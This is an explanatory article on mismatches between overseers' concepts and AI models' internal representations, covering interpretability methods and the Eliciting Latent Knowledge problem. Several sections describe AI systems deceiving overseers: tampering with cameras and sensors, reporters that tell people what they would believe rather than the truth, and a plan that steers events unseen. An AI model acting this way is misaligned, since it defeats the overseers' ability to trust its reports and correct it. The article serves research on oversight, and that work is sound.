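# Mismatch between overseers' concepts and the representations AI models learn

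## Expert concepts and learned representations

In artificial intelligence, an ontology mismatch occurs when the parts of a model's description of the world do not correspond simply to the parts of people's descriptions. "Ontology" here means only the kinds of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. The mismatch matters most to overseers, the people or teams who judge whether a model's outputs or reasoning are acceptable, such as a radiologist who checks an image classifier's findings. Overseers work with a concept vocabulary, the set of named distinctions they can recognise and use in a judgement. A radiologist's vocabulary contains "fracture" and "enlarged heart", and a colleague who hears either phrase knows roughly what to look for on the film.

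Most models never receive such a vocabulary. Their developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the model ends up with whatever internal distinctions reduced its errors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Overseers still have to describe the result in the words they have, and those words may not identify whatever produced the model's answer.

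### How training shapes a representation

A neural network converts an input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Each layer's computation depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network a new example, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the error.

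Human words enter a classifier's training only through the labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes trained networks as approximations of the best possible predictor. If every misclassification counts equally, the best predictor gives each input $x$ the label $y$ with the highest conditional probability, $\arg\max_y P(y \mid x)$. Any cue in $x$ that helps estimate that probability is useful, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

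*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models come to rely on unintended cues, uses the running example of a network that must sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The network gets images and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. Most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, so the network can score well by using the background. Networks often rely on the cue that is easier to learn or less noisy in the data.

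How easy a property is to learn also affects how much of the representation it takes up. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of the same inputs, one a simple linear function of them and the other highly nonlinear. It reported both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer's values across inputs, and the hard one for around 5%. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Someone who inspected this layer would mostly see the easy property, although the network depended on both equally. The concept most important to an overseer could well account for a similarly small share of the variance.

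### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a component of a representation, often a direction, that varies with some property of the input. A layer of $d$ neurons represents an input as $d$ numbers, which define a point $h$ in $d$-dimensional space. When a feature is a direction $\phi$ in that space, the product $\phi^{\top}h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts lie along directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

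One common way to find features is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a chosen concept in a model's representations. Researchers collect inputs with and without the concept, record the model's representation of each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of this method. A probe can only find a concept that somebody was already looking for. And a successful probe shows that the representation contains information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

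A sparse autoencoder needs no human labels. It is a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $z$, and training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in $z$, so that most of its entries stay at zero for any one input. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and names the feature. This last step reintroduces human vocabulary, which leaves room for wishful labelling.

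The features are also less stable than their names suggest. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. The features also miss some of the information in the model's internal activity. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computation.

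### Five kinds of mismatch

Freiesleben offers a workable standard for a match. Part of a model represents a concept if the part activates on instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A model can fail this standard in at least five ways, which call for different remedies.

Experts sometimes have no word for the cue a model uses. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that the program had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of. This is a guess about the program's internal workings, and they add that nobody yet understands what the pattern was.

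Probably more often, experts have a word for the cue a model uses but did not expect the model to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model for sheet-metal manufacturing that predicted product quality from the speed of production and neglected the forces applied to the metal. Sharkey and colleagues mention another model that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The whole difficulty is in finding such cues, since any overseer can understand and object to them once someone has found them.

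A problem that is harder to notice arises when a model and an expert share a word but apply it to different cases. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, to remind readers that the unit probably departs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Barez and colleagues describe a sparse-autoencoder feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A person who named the feature from its strongest examples would have no reason to suspect that it misses this word.

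An expert concept may also be absent from the model or spread across many of its units. Freiesleben re-examines a well-known attempt to match units in image networks with concepts that people had marked in the images. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane", but only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, even though an overlap of only 4% between the unit's active region and the marked region counted as a match. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the early layers of a chess network stay close to human concepts, while the later layers diverge from them.

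However, it is hard to prove that a model lacks a concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a failed search for a clean sparse-autoencoder feature may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer, dictionary size or dataset. In one example from the review by Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one.

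Finally, the model's parts may not correspond to concepts at all. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations, in which several separate mechanisms handle one concept and each interferes with mechanisms that should be unrelated. If that holds widely, a dictionary from model parts to human words would have no stable parts to list. This is a hypothesis that grew out of observations of small evolved networks. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on encrypted data without decrypting it, to show that a system can in principle compute correctly while its intermediate numbers look like noise. Nobody has shown that trained networks are this hard to interpret.

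New words help when a model uses a cue that experts haven't named, because experts can learn the cue and add it to their vocabulary. New words help little when the model's parts are fractured. When one word refers to both the overseer's concept and a different one in the model, the overseer first needs a reason to suspect a problem.

### Shortcut, confounder or discovery

A mismatch between a model's representations and human concepts is not necessarily an error. Freiesleben distinguishes four kinds of cue that a classifier might use to recognise, say, a sweater: its shape, which defines it; pleats, a likely sign that people also use; a typical knitted texture, a likely sign that people tend to ignore; and a background that happens to recur in the photographs, which is a quirk of the dataset. Only the background is plainly a faulty cue. The texture is a sound one, though unfamiliar to a human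 judge, and Freiesleben reports experiments suggesting that networks rely on many cues of this sort, which continue to predict well on new images.

An overseer who meets an unfamiliar cue has to find out what it is. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from photographs of patients. If it relies on the hospital's name in the corner of the picture, it has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails on data gathered differently. Testing the model at another hospital would expose the shortcut. If the model relies on grey hair instead, it would pass that test, because older people everywhere have more grey hair and more heart disease. Age is a confounder here, a factor linked to both the cue and the outcome that makes the cue predictive even though it isn't part of the disease. To detect the confounding, the overseer has to compare patients of the same age.

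If the model uses a change in the skin that still predicts disease among patients of the same age, at several hospitals, the change may be a real sign of the disease that physicians had not recorded. An unmeasured factor could still explain the link, but an independent measurement or a known biological mechanism would strengthen the case.

Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the water in the background would be the relevant cue and the bird's appearance would be the spurious one. Identifying spurious cues therefore requires knowing what people want from the model, which cannot be learned by inspecting the model alone.

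### A feature that agrees at one clinic

If a model's feature and an expert's concept pick out the same cases, that can be weak evidence that they are the same concept. In an invented example with invented numbers, a radiologist's concept "enlarged heart" and one feature of a model agree on 96% of cases at one clinic and 70% at another. The feature tracks the width of the heart's shadow on the film, while the radiologist also allows for the patient's position. When a portable machine X-rays a bedridden patient from the front, the heart lies further from the detector and casts a larger shadow.

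Say that the feature and the radiologist agree on 98% of ordinary films and 58% of portable ones. Portable films make up 5% of the total at the first clinic and 70% at the second, so the overall agreement is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.58 = 0.96 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.30 \times 0.98 + 0.70 \times 0.58 = 0.70 .$$

Neither the feature nor the radiologist's concept differs between the two places. Only the mix of patients does.

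An auditor at the first clinic draws fifty films at random and compares the feature with the radiologist's judgement. The probability that the two agree on all fifty is $0.96^{50}$, or about 13%, even though the feature is wrong on three films in ten at the other clinic. A larger random sample would bring the auditor's estimate closer to the first clinic's true agreement rate of 96%, but it would not measure agreement at the other clinic.

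Ten portable films would be far more likely to reveal a mismatch than fifty random ones, since the chance that all ten agree is $0.58^{10}$, or less than half of one per cent. But the auditor would only know to pick portable films if they already suspected that the machine mattered. Agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence of a shared concept, because many different concepts give the same answers on those cases, and the cases where their answers differ are rare or missing.

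### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theoretical work examines whether training on human judgements could, even in principle, solve ontology identification, the problem of finding how a model's internal variables correspond to human concepts. Attempts to train an honest translator test whether any known method solves it in practice. Comparisons between independently trained systems, and between models and people, provide evidence on the separate question of how common mismatch is. They also provide evidence on whether the gap will close by itself as models grow, a view that Hewitt and colleagues describe and reject.

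Concept bottleneck models must first predict human concepts from a list named by experts, then predict the outcome from those concepts. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept frustration* that these models can lose accuracy when the outcome depends on a concept missing from the list.

In medicine, researchers can audit a classifier with counterfactual images (copies altered to change its prediction) to find which cues affect it and whether physicians recognise them. Other medical studies test whether models can predict facts that no specialist can read from the same image. Success shows that a signal exists but doesn't identify it. When a scientific finding began with an unexpected cue, later measurements can show whether the cue was real, though people mostly remember the cases where it was. Teaching studies test whether experts can learn a concept taken from a model.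 In language models, researchers can alter an internal feature and observe the output to test whether a model that encodes a human concept also uses it.

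## The ontology identification argument

The argument began as a problem about goals. Programmers often state an artificial agent's goal as a utility function, a rule that scores how good each state of the world is. The rule has to refer to something in the agent's model of the world, so if the agent later replaces that model, the rule may refer to nothing in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) called this an ontological crisis.

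De Blanc's example is an agent that starts with a classical model of physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to specify. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear at all, so it is not obvious how the agent should score a state. Programmers could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same format whatever the model. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and an agent that maximises a reading may interfere with the sensor instead.

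He proposed to translate the goal instead. Let $U$ score the states of the old model $O_0$, and let $\phi$ be a map that takes each state of the new model $O_1$ to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. Then $U \circ \phi$ (first translate, then score) is a utility function for the new model. To choose $\phi$, de Blanc added a return map $\psi$ and required that either model be able to simulate the other. For every action $x$,

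$$T_1^x \approx \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi ,$$

where $T^x$ holds the probabilities that $x$ leads from each state to each other state. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of the action there, and translating back should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same must hold in the other direction, and the two models must predict similar sensor readings.

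De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, a search program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the middle cell almost evenly between the old inner cells. The translated goal gave a score of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones.

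### A goal stated in atoms

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given vast computing power. This goal avoids the complexity of human values, which could otherwise explain why goals for AI are hard to specify. The amount of diamond can be defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky thought that in the simplest version of the puzzle, the main remaining difficulty is finding the diamond inside the agent's model of the world.

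*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky set up to explain such questions, works through an attempt to specify a goal about diamonds. It begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its sensor readings. These programs can represent the world in any format, so there is no general way to find the diamonds in them. The article then restricts the agent to one format, simulated universes of classical atoms, in which the number 6 marks each carbon atom and a list beside it gives the atoms bonded to it. The programmers in the story, who know chemistry but not nuclear physics, can now write the goal as a count of 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

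Then the agent's experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, which none of its permitted universes contain. The simplest explanation still open to it is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent's goal now concerns the amount of diamond around that imaginary computer, so its behavior in the real universe is unpredictable.

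A sensible agent would hopefully conclude instead that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and has no formula for it. Rebinding can also require a decision that the old goal does not settle. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal that treated carbon atoms as indivisible does not specify whether it counts as carbon.

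In a comment below the article, a reader objects that the whole problem is an artifact of the toy example. The reader argues that hard-coding a model of the world and then pointing to the diamonds in it would obviously fail anyway, while an agent that had learned the word "diamond" from experience could revise its understanding of the word along with its physics. The objection seems right about hard-coded goals, and the article itself predicts that the trouble would start long before any new physics, as soon as a learning agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. But the difficulty also arises in learning, because people would have to teach the word by examples, and more than one quantity inside the agent might fit all the examples they can give.

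### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this difficulty into a question about oversight. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, that uses sensors and machinery to guard a diamond. A learned model, the predictor, takes recent video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, people (or a model that imitates them) judge the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

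Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still make the diamond look safe. A predictor that gets this video right presumably represents the tampering internally, because the tampering affects what the video shows. This information is the "latent knowledge" of the title. To extract it, Christiano and colleagues add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

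The obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell what happened from the video and the actions, and any tampering is blatant. People answer questions about these cases, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Its developers hope that it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault.

To examine that hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables (the nodes) joined by arrows. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes pointing to it. In a small Bayes net, arrows might run from "a robber got in" to "the diamond is in the room" and from there to "the camera shows a diamond". Inference means fixing the nodes whose values are known and using the laws of probability to calculate how likely each value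 of the other nodes is. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, and infers everything else, including the second part of the video. Christiano and colleagues assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes.

### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with the possible values "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such node. It has one node for every point $(x, y, z)$ in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translation is simple here. A program goes through the points until it finds the diamond, looks up which of the three human descriptions covers that point, and sets the human node accordingly. If the predictor is uncertain, the program adds up probabilities:

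$$P(\text{inside the vault}) = \sum_{(x,y,z)\,\in\,\text{vault}} P(\text{diamond at } (x,y,z)) .$$

A reporter that fills in every human node this way, and then answers from those nodes, is a direct translator. The example may make the job look easier than it is, because people already know which coordinates lie inside the vault. But the robber's pack moves, so even in this example the program must first find the pack among millions of points, which requires defining a pack in terms of points.

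The reporter can also fill in the human nodes by using only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a human simulator.

In a hypothetical case, a thief has taken the diamond from the vault and left the camera showing an old picture of it. The predictor therefore gives only a 2% probability that the diamond is still there, and the direct translator answers 2%. A person watching the video initially believes that thefts happen 1% of the time and that one thief in ten could fake the picture perfectly. After seeing the diamond on screen, they should put the chance that it is safe at $0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.1)$, or about 99.9%, which is the human simulator's answer.

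Christiano had written out the same contrast in symbols earlier that year, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let $S$ be the possible histories of the world as people describe them and $S'$ the possible histories as the AI describes them, and let $O$ and $O'$ give the video that each history would produce. The intended map $c$ takes each $s'$ in $S'$ to the history in $S$ that describes the same events. The indirect map goes through the video:

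$$c^*(s') = P\big(s \mid O(s) = O'(s')\big) .$$

If a cat is really in the room, both maps give "cat". If somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat, $c$ gives "hacked camera" but $c^*$ still gives "cat", because $c^*$ depends only on the video and the two videos are identical. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which devised the SmartVault, makes the same point with two worlds that look alike on camera, one with the diamond and one without.

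De Blanc's method of translation has the same weakness. It favors maps under which the two models behave alike and predict the same readings, and a map that translates a well-disguised theft as "the diamond is safe" can meet both criteria. Christiano and colleagues mention this in a footnote, adding that de Blanc had not claimed to solve the worst case.

The argument has three premises. First, people can reliably label only the cases they understand. Second, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same correct answers on those cases. Third, the training loss does not favor the translator, because it measures only how well the answers match the labels. Training may therefore produce a human simulator with a perfect score. Each premise has a serious objection.

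### Could people learn to label the hard cases?

The most direct reply is to widen the range of cases that people understand. More cameras would help somewhat, and Christiano and colleagues do not object to them, but they do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them. They instead consider better sources of labels.

One such source is a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the camera is fine. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly, and training will remove it. But a reporter that imitates a more diligent person who checks all hundred will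 remain. It fails only on weaknesses outside the human Bayes net, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory that relies on an undiscovered fact about transistors.

AI assistants might then help people discover that fact. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that assistants can speed up science and report their findings honestly. They still see no reason why science should keep pace with gradient descent, which trains the predictor by adjusting its weights step by step. For comparison, they point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might well take far fewer resources than training a model that could explain to people why each protein folds as it does.

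This step depends on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a solution need little more computation than training the predictor without any safeguards. They set this requirement because developers would be tempted to skip a method that needed much more. An overseer with a larger budget or more patience might close some of the gap. Christiano and colleagues also admit that someone could still show that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent learns.

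### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is so good at finding useful models, people could let it choose what they should believe. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. Let $z$ be a proposed change to the human Bayes net. A learned model estimates how a person, with AI assistants, would predict the training data after accepting $z$. The procedure then searches for the $z$ that maximises

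$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z) ,$$

where $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the change and each term of the sum measures how well they would predict one outcome $y_i$ from its input $x_i$. With the winning $z$ in hand, people operate the vault and label the results. Ideally $z$ would teach them about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. The labels would then cover the transistor attack, and a reporter that imitated the old human net would get them wrong.

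However, the search may not preserve the familiar nodes, because it rewards prediction. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no node for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but could not tell whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues note that the net might also keep the old names but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. The plausibility term does not rule this out, because its penalty is fixed for any given $z$, while the reward for better predictions grows with every example.

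Christiano and colleagues argue that people could still inspect the new net, and that inspecting a working model may be far easier than discovering it. They compare this to receiving, from aliens who simulate our universe, the simulation's source code and a program that renders it as video. Working out the code from scratch might take tens of thousands of years. Finding which parts of the running code correspond to people and furniture might take only a few, and the right correspondence could well be obvious once someone found it. However, they could not describe a procedure for recognising the right correspondence that would work for any net. Without one, people would still have an excellent predictor and no reliable way to get answers from it.

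### Lower-level, higher-level and messy mismatches

One way a predictor could lack the familiar nodes is by describing the world at a lower level than people do, for instance in terms of atoms rather than solid objects and fluids. De Blanc's quantum example and the diamond maximizer both involve this mismatch, as do most of the standard illustrations. Christiano and colleagues find it a useful picture but do not think it very likely. If it did occur, they expect it would be among the easier cases to translate, and that ordinary science would have a good chance of keeping up.

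A predictor might also work at a higher level. One example in the argument is an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology and never refers to what any individual believes or wants. It would still accurately predict what individuals say, so a reporter could answer questions about them by predicting their words, without using any representation of their beliefs.

They worry far more about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal parts are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. As evidence, they point to large language models, inside which researchers recognise some structures and computations but not a great many others. In a footnote they suggest that a mess might include rules of thumb about how to think that are inseparable from beliefs about particular things. They add that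 more optimistic accounts are plausible, and that too little was known to choose between them. If different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, as theories of "natural latents" predict, messy mismatches should be rare.

Pärnpuu's (2016) philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, classifies changes of model differently. Some changes alter the model's granularity, or level of detail, ranging from simple reductions to cases where the old and new categories are incommensurable. Others alter only the context. A pointing finger, for example, is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. Changes of context are hard to rank from lower to higher level, but they may matter a good deal to overseers. The radiologist allows for the patient's position when calling a heart enlarged, while the model measures only the heart's shadow, yet both describe the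 film at much the same level of detail.

### Do both reporters fit the labels?

In practice the labels would contain mistakes, and these favour the human simulator. Whenever a person confidently gives a wrong answer, the simulator reproduces it and scores well, while the translator gives the correct answer and scores worse. Wording causes a similar problem. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that a model which must match the human's exact words needs a good understanding of how people think. The post's author replied with a proposal to penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative.

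Christiano and colleagues adopt this rule and suggest further remedies, such as using an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong and rechecking any example that has an unusually large influence on the reporter. Producing a billion labels without a single error would require an error rate below one in a billion. They think this may be feasible if the checkers concentrate on the doubtful cases. The assumption of flawless labels favors the translator, so removing it makes the argument stronger.

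One reason to doubt the premise is that a human simulator has to carry out human inference, which can be extremely hard in a rich Bayes net. A real simulator would use shortcuts, and on some training cases it might make mistakes that the translator would not, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would contain enough such cases to make training favor the translator, but they had no method for building one.

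### Is the translator simpler?

Gradient descent favours some solutions over others even when they score equally well on the training data, and there is an intuitive case that it would favour the translator over the human simulator. The predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, so the translator only has to put that into words, whereas the human simulator must contain an entire model of how people see the world. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible on its face.

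The difficulty is that the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's size depends on the distance between the human model and the predictor's, which has no obvious limit. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Observers in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. They recognise objects by their size and behaviour, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. To report on an object, the translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the object behaves, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler of the two.

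The simulator may also require less new machinery. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that an AI that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to produce human-sounding answers, whereas it may need new machinery to put its own information into words.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano writes that the argument for the simulator's simplicity "just doesn't feel that solid" and recommends checking it against specific examples. The Game of Life is one such example, but its objects are large by stipulation, and nobody had measured the two sizes for a real predictor. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likens the choice between the reporters to a coin flip. The comparison is fair in that the training data don't settle which reporter is learned, but the true odds could strongly favor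 either one. Developers could also try to change the odds by adding penalties that select the translator.

### Is a Bayes net a fair stand-in?

Neither neural networks nor people perform textbook inference over tidy nodes. Christiano and colleagues agree, and expect any real predictor to reason messily, with rules of thumb, correlations and perhaps different models for different situations.

They defend the Bayes net example first by appealing to their method, a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. The breaker wins with one coherent failure, however unlikely, so a predictor that uses a Bayes net only needs to be possible. They add that a realistic predictor would probably use something like inference in a Bayes net for at least part of its work, and that it would be strange for a training method to work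 on a messy model but fail on a clean one. Messiness might change the scale at which the method fails. As a caricature, they say that a method that breaks down for Bayes nets with a billion parameters might last until a trillion in a messy system. They also considered other kinds of model, including deduction in formal logic, and report that these did not change their conclusions.

The defence succeeds against anyone who claims a guarantee, but it does much less to show that the problem will occur. A method could fail on some Bayes nets and still work on every network that people actually train, if those networks have a helpful property that Bayes nets in general lack. The obvious candidate is the tendency of concepts to lie along single directions, since a reporter that only has to read off a direction is very simple. Christiano and colleagues similarly concede that when a single neuron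 encodes the answer to a question, finding it is relatively straightforward. The hard cases are those in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and an argument about what is possible cannot establish how common they are.

A Bayes net may also leave out some difficulties. A predictor might train a smaller model while it runs, or search for plans inside its own calculations, and the smaller model could then hold information that the outer reporter misses. Christiano and colleagues call such systems learned optimizers. They did not know how hard these would be to handle, so they were unsure whether ontology identification made up "50% or 5%" of the remaining difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps one half.

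### What a perfect translator leaves out

The three premises assume that a correct translation exists. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They rely instead on cases where the answer is clear. For example, suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes if nobody has touched the chair, even though nothing in the fields stays the same. But if somebody has swapped it for a copy, the claim that nothing has happened to it is false in any ontology.

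In other cases, the right answer is less clear. Suppose people attribute influenza to miasma, or bad air, and the AI attributes it to viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, a translator should probably answer that miasma was present, because the pattern people use the word to describe has a real cause. It should not give that answer if someone poisoned the guests. Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure, since the human theory is too poor to determine the right one. They consider only "narrow" questions, whose answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened.

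Even a perfect answer to a narrow question can omit what matters, because the map $c$ discards everything that people have no way to describe. Where the AI's model includes bacteria, people who have never heard of them can say only "Alice is sick", and the rest looks like noise to them. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* applies this to a plan that involves tiny machines unknown to people. A truthful translator could report that people were in control of events while the machines were steering them. Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem but came to think that it probably was not. He reasoned, without being certain, that events people cannot describe do harm only through effects they can describe, and that an AI that plans around those effects must represent them somewhere. The later work with Cotra and Xu places one kind of harm outside the scope of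 narrow questions, namely a slow change in what people value, brought about by means that they would mistake for chance.

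## Attempts to train an honest translator

Correct answers on easy cases do not separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues looked for some other difference between them that training could act on. Their general recipe is to pick the reporter $r$ that minimises

$$L(r) + \lambda R(r) ,$$

where $L$ counts errors on the labelled questions and $R$ is a penalty that depends on how the reporter is built or how it computes. With flawless labels both reporters have the same $L$, and training selects whichever has the lower $R$. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties. For each, they could describe a possible predictor with which the human simulator would still win.

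### Penalties on length and computing time

A complexity penalty favors reporters that take less information to specify. Developers already use rough versions of it, such as weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero. This would help if the translator is simpler than the simulator, as it may well be when the predictor is small. Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as how many people are in the room. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need the entire human model to answer well.

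The problem arises with very large predictors, as in the Game of Life example. Suppose different predictors represent the room as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields. Each lower-level representation plausibly makes the definition of "person" longer without making the simulator longer, so eventually the translator becomes the longer program, even for a single question. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example isn't particularly realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but they add that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

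Christiano and colleagues found penalizing computing time much more promising than penalizing complexity, because a simulator has to work through the human Bayes net to answer even one question. A big enough predictor could defeat this penalty too, since in a net of $10^{13}$ nodes almost any question might require checking a great many of them. But the translator reuses inference that the predictor has already done, and the computation this saves may grow with the predictor. This helps only if the training includes questions where reuse saves time, which not every hard question does. An encrypted message, for instance, could stump both reporters equally.

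### A penalty on downstream variables

A predictor computes some of its values before others, and the predicted video comes last. A reporter that relies on the video seems suspicious when the predictor computed the diamond's location much earlier. Developers could therefore let the reporter choose which internal values to read and penalize it for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

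Suppose a robber takes the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips long afterwards. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the rip because what a person would believe depends on it.

A more careful robber reverses the order, first rigging the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then going through with the theft only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but its computation already shows that people will believe the diamond is safe. Suppose a reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It stops earlier than the translator and incurs a smaller penalty. People's beliefs are correct in the training cases, so this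 reporter's answers always match the labels.

### A penalty on working with many predictors

The translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give gibberish with a different predictor. The simulator reads only the actions and the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers.

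A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. It then works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score. A complexity penalty would count the stored description against it, but that description can be short even if the predictor is large. For example, a simulated universe with an enormous number of atoms takes a huge amount of computation to run, but its description is short because all the atoms obey the same few laws.

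Overseers might instead compare a reporter's answers across inputs. If tampering occurs in two nearly identical worlds but is obvious in only one, a simulator will report it only there, which should look odd. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to pass any consistency check people can apply, because otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. They say this argument is far from conclusive.

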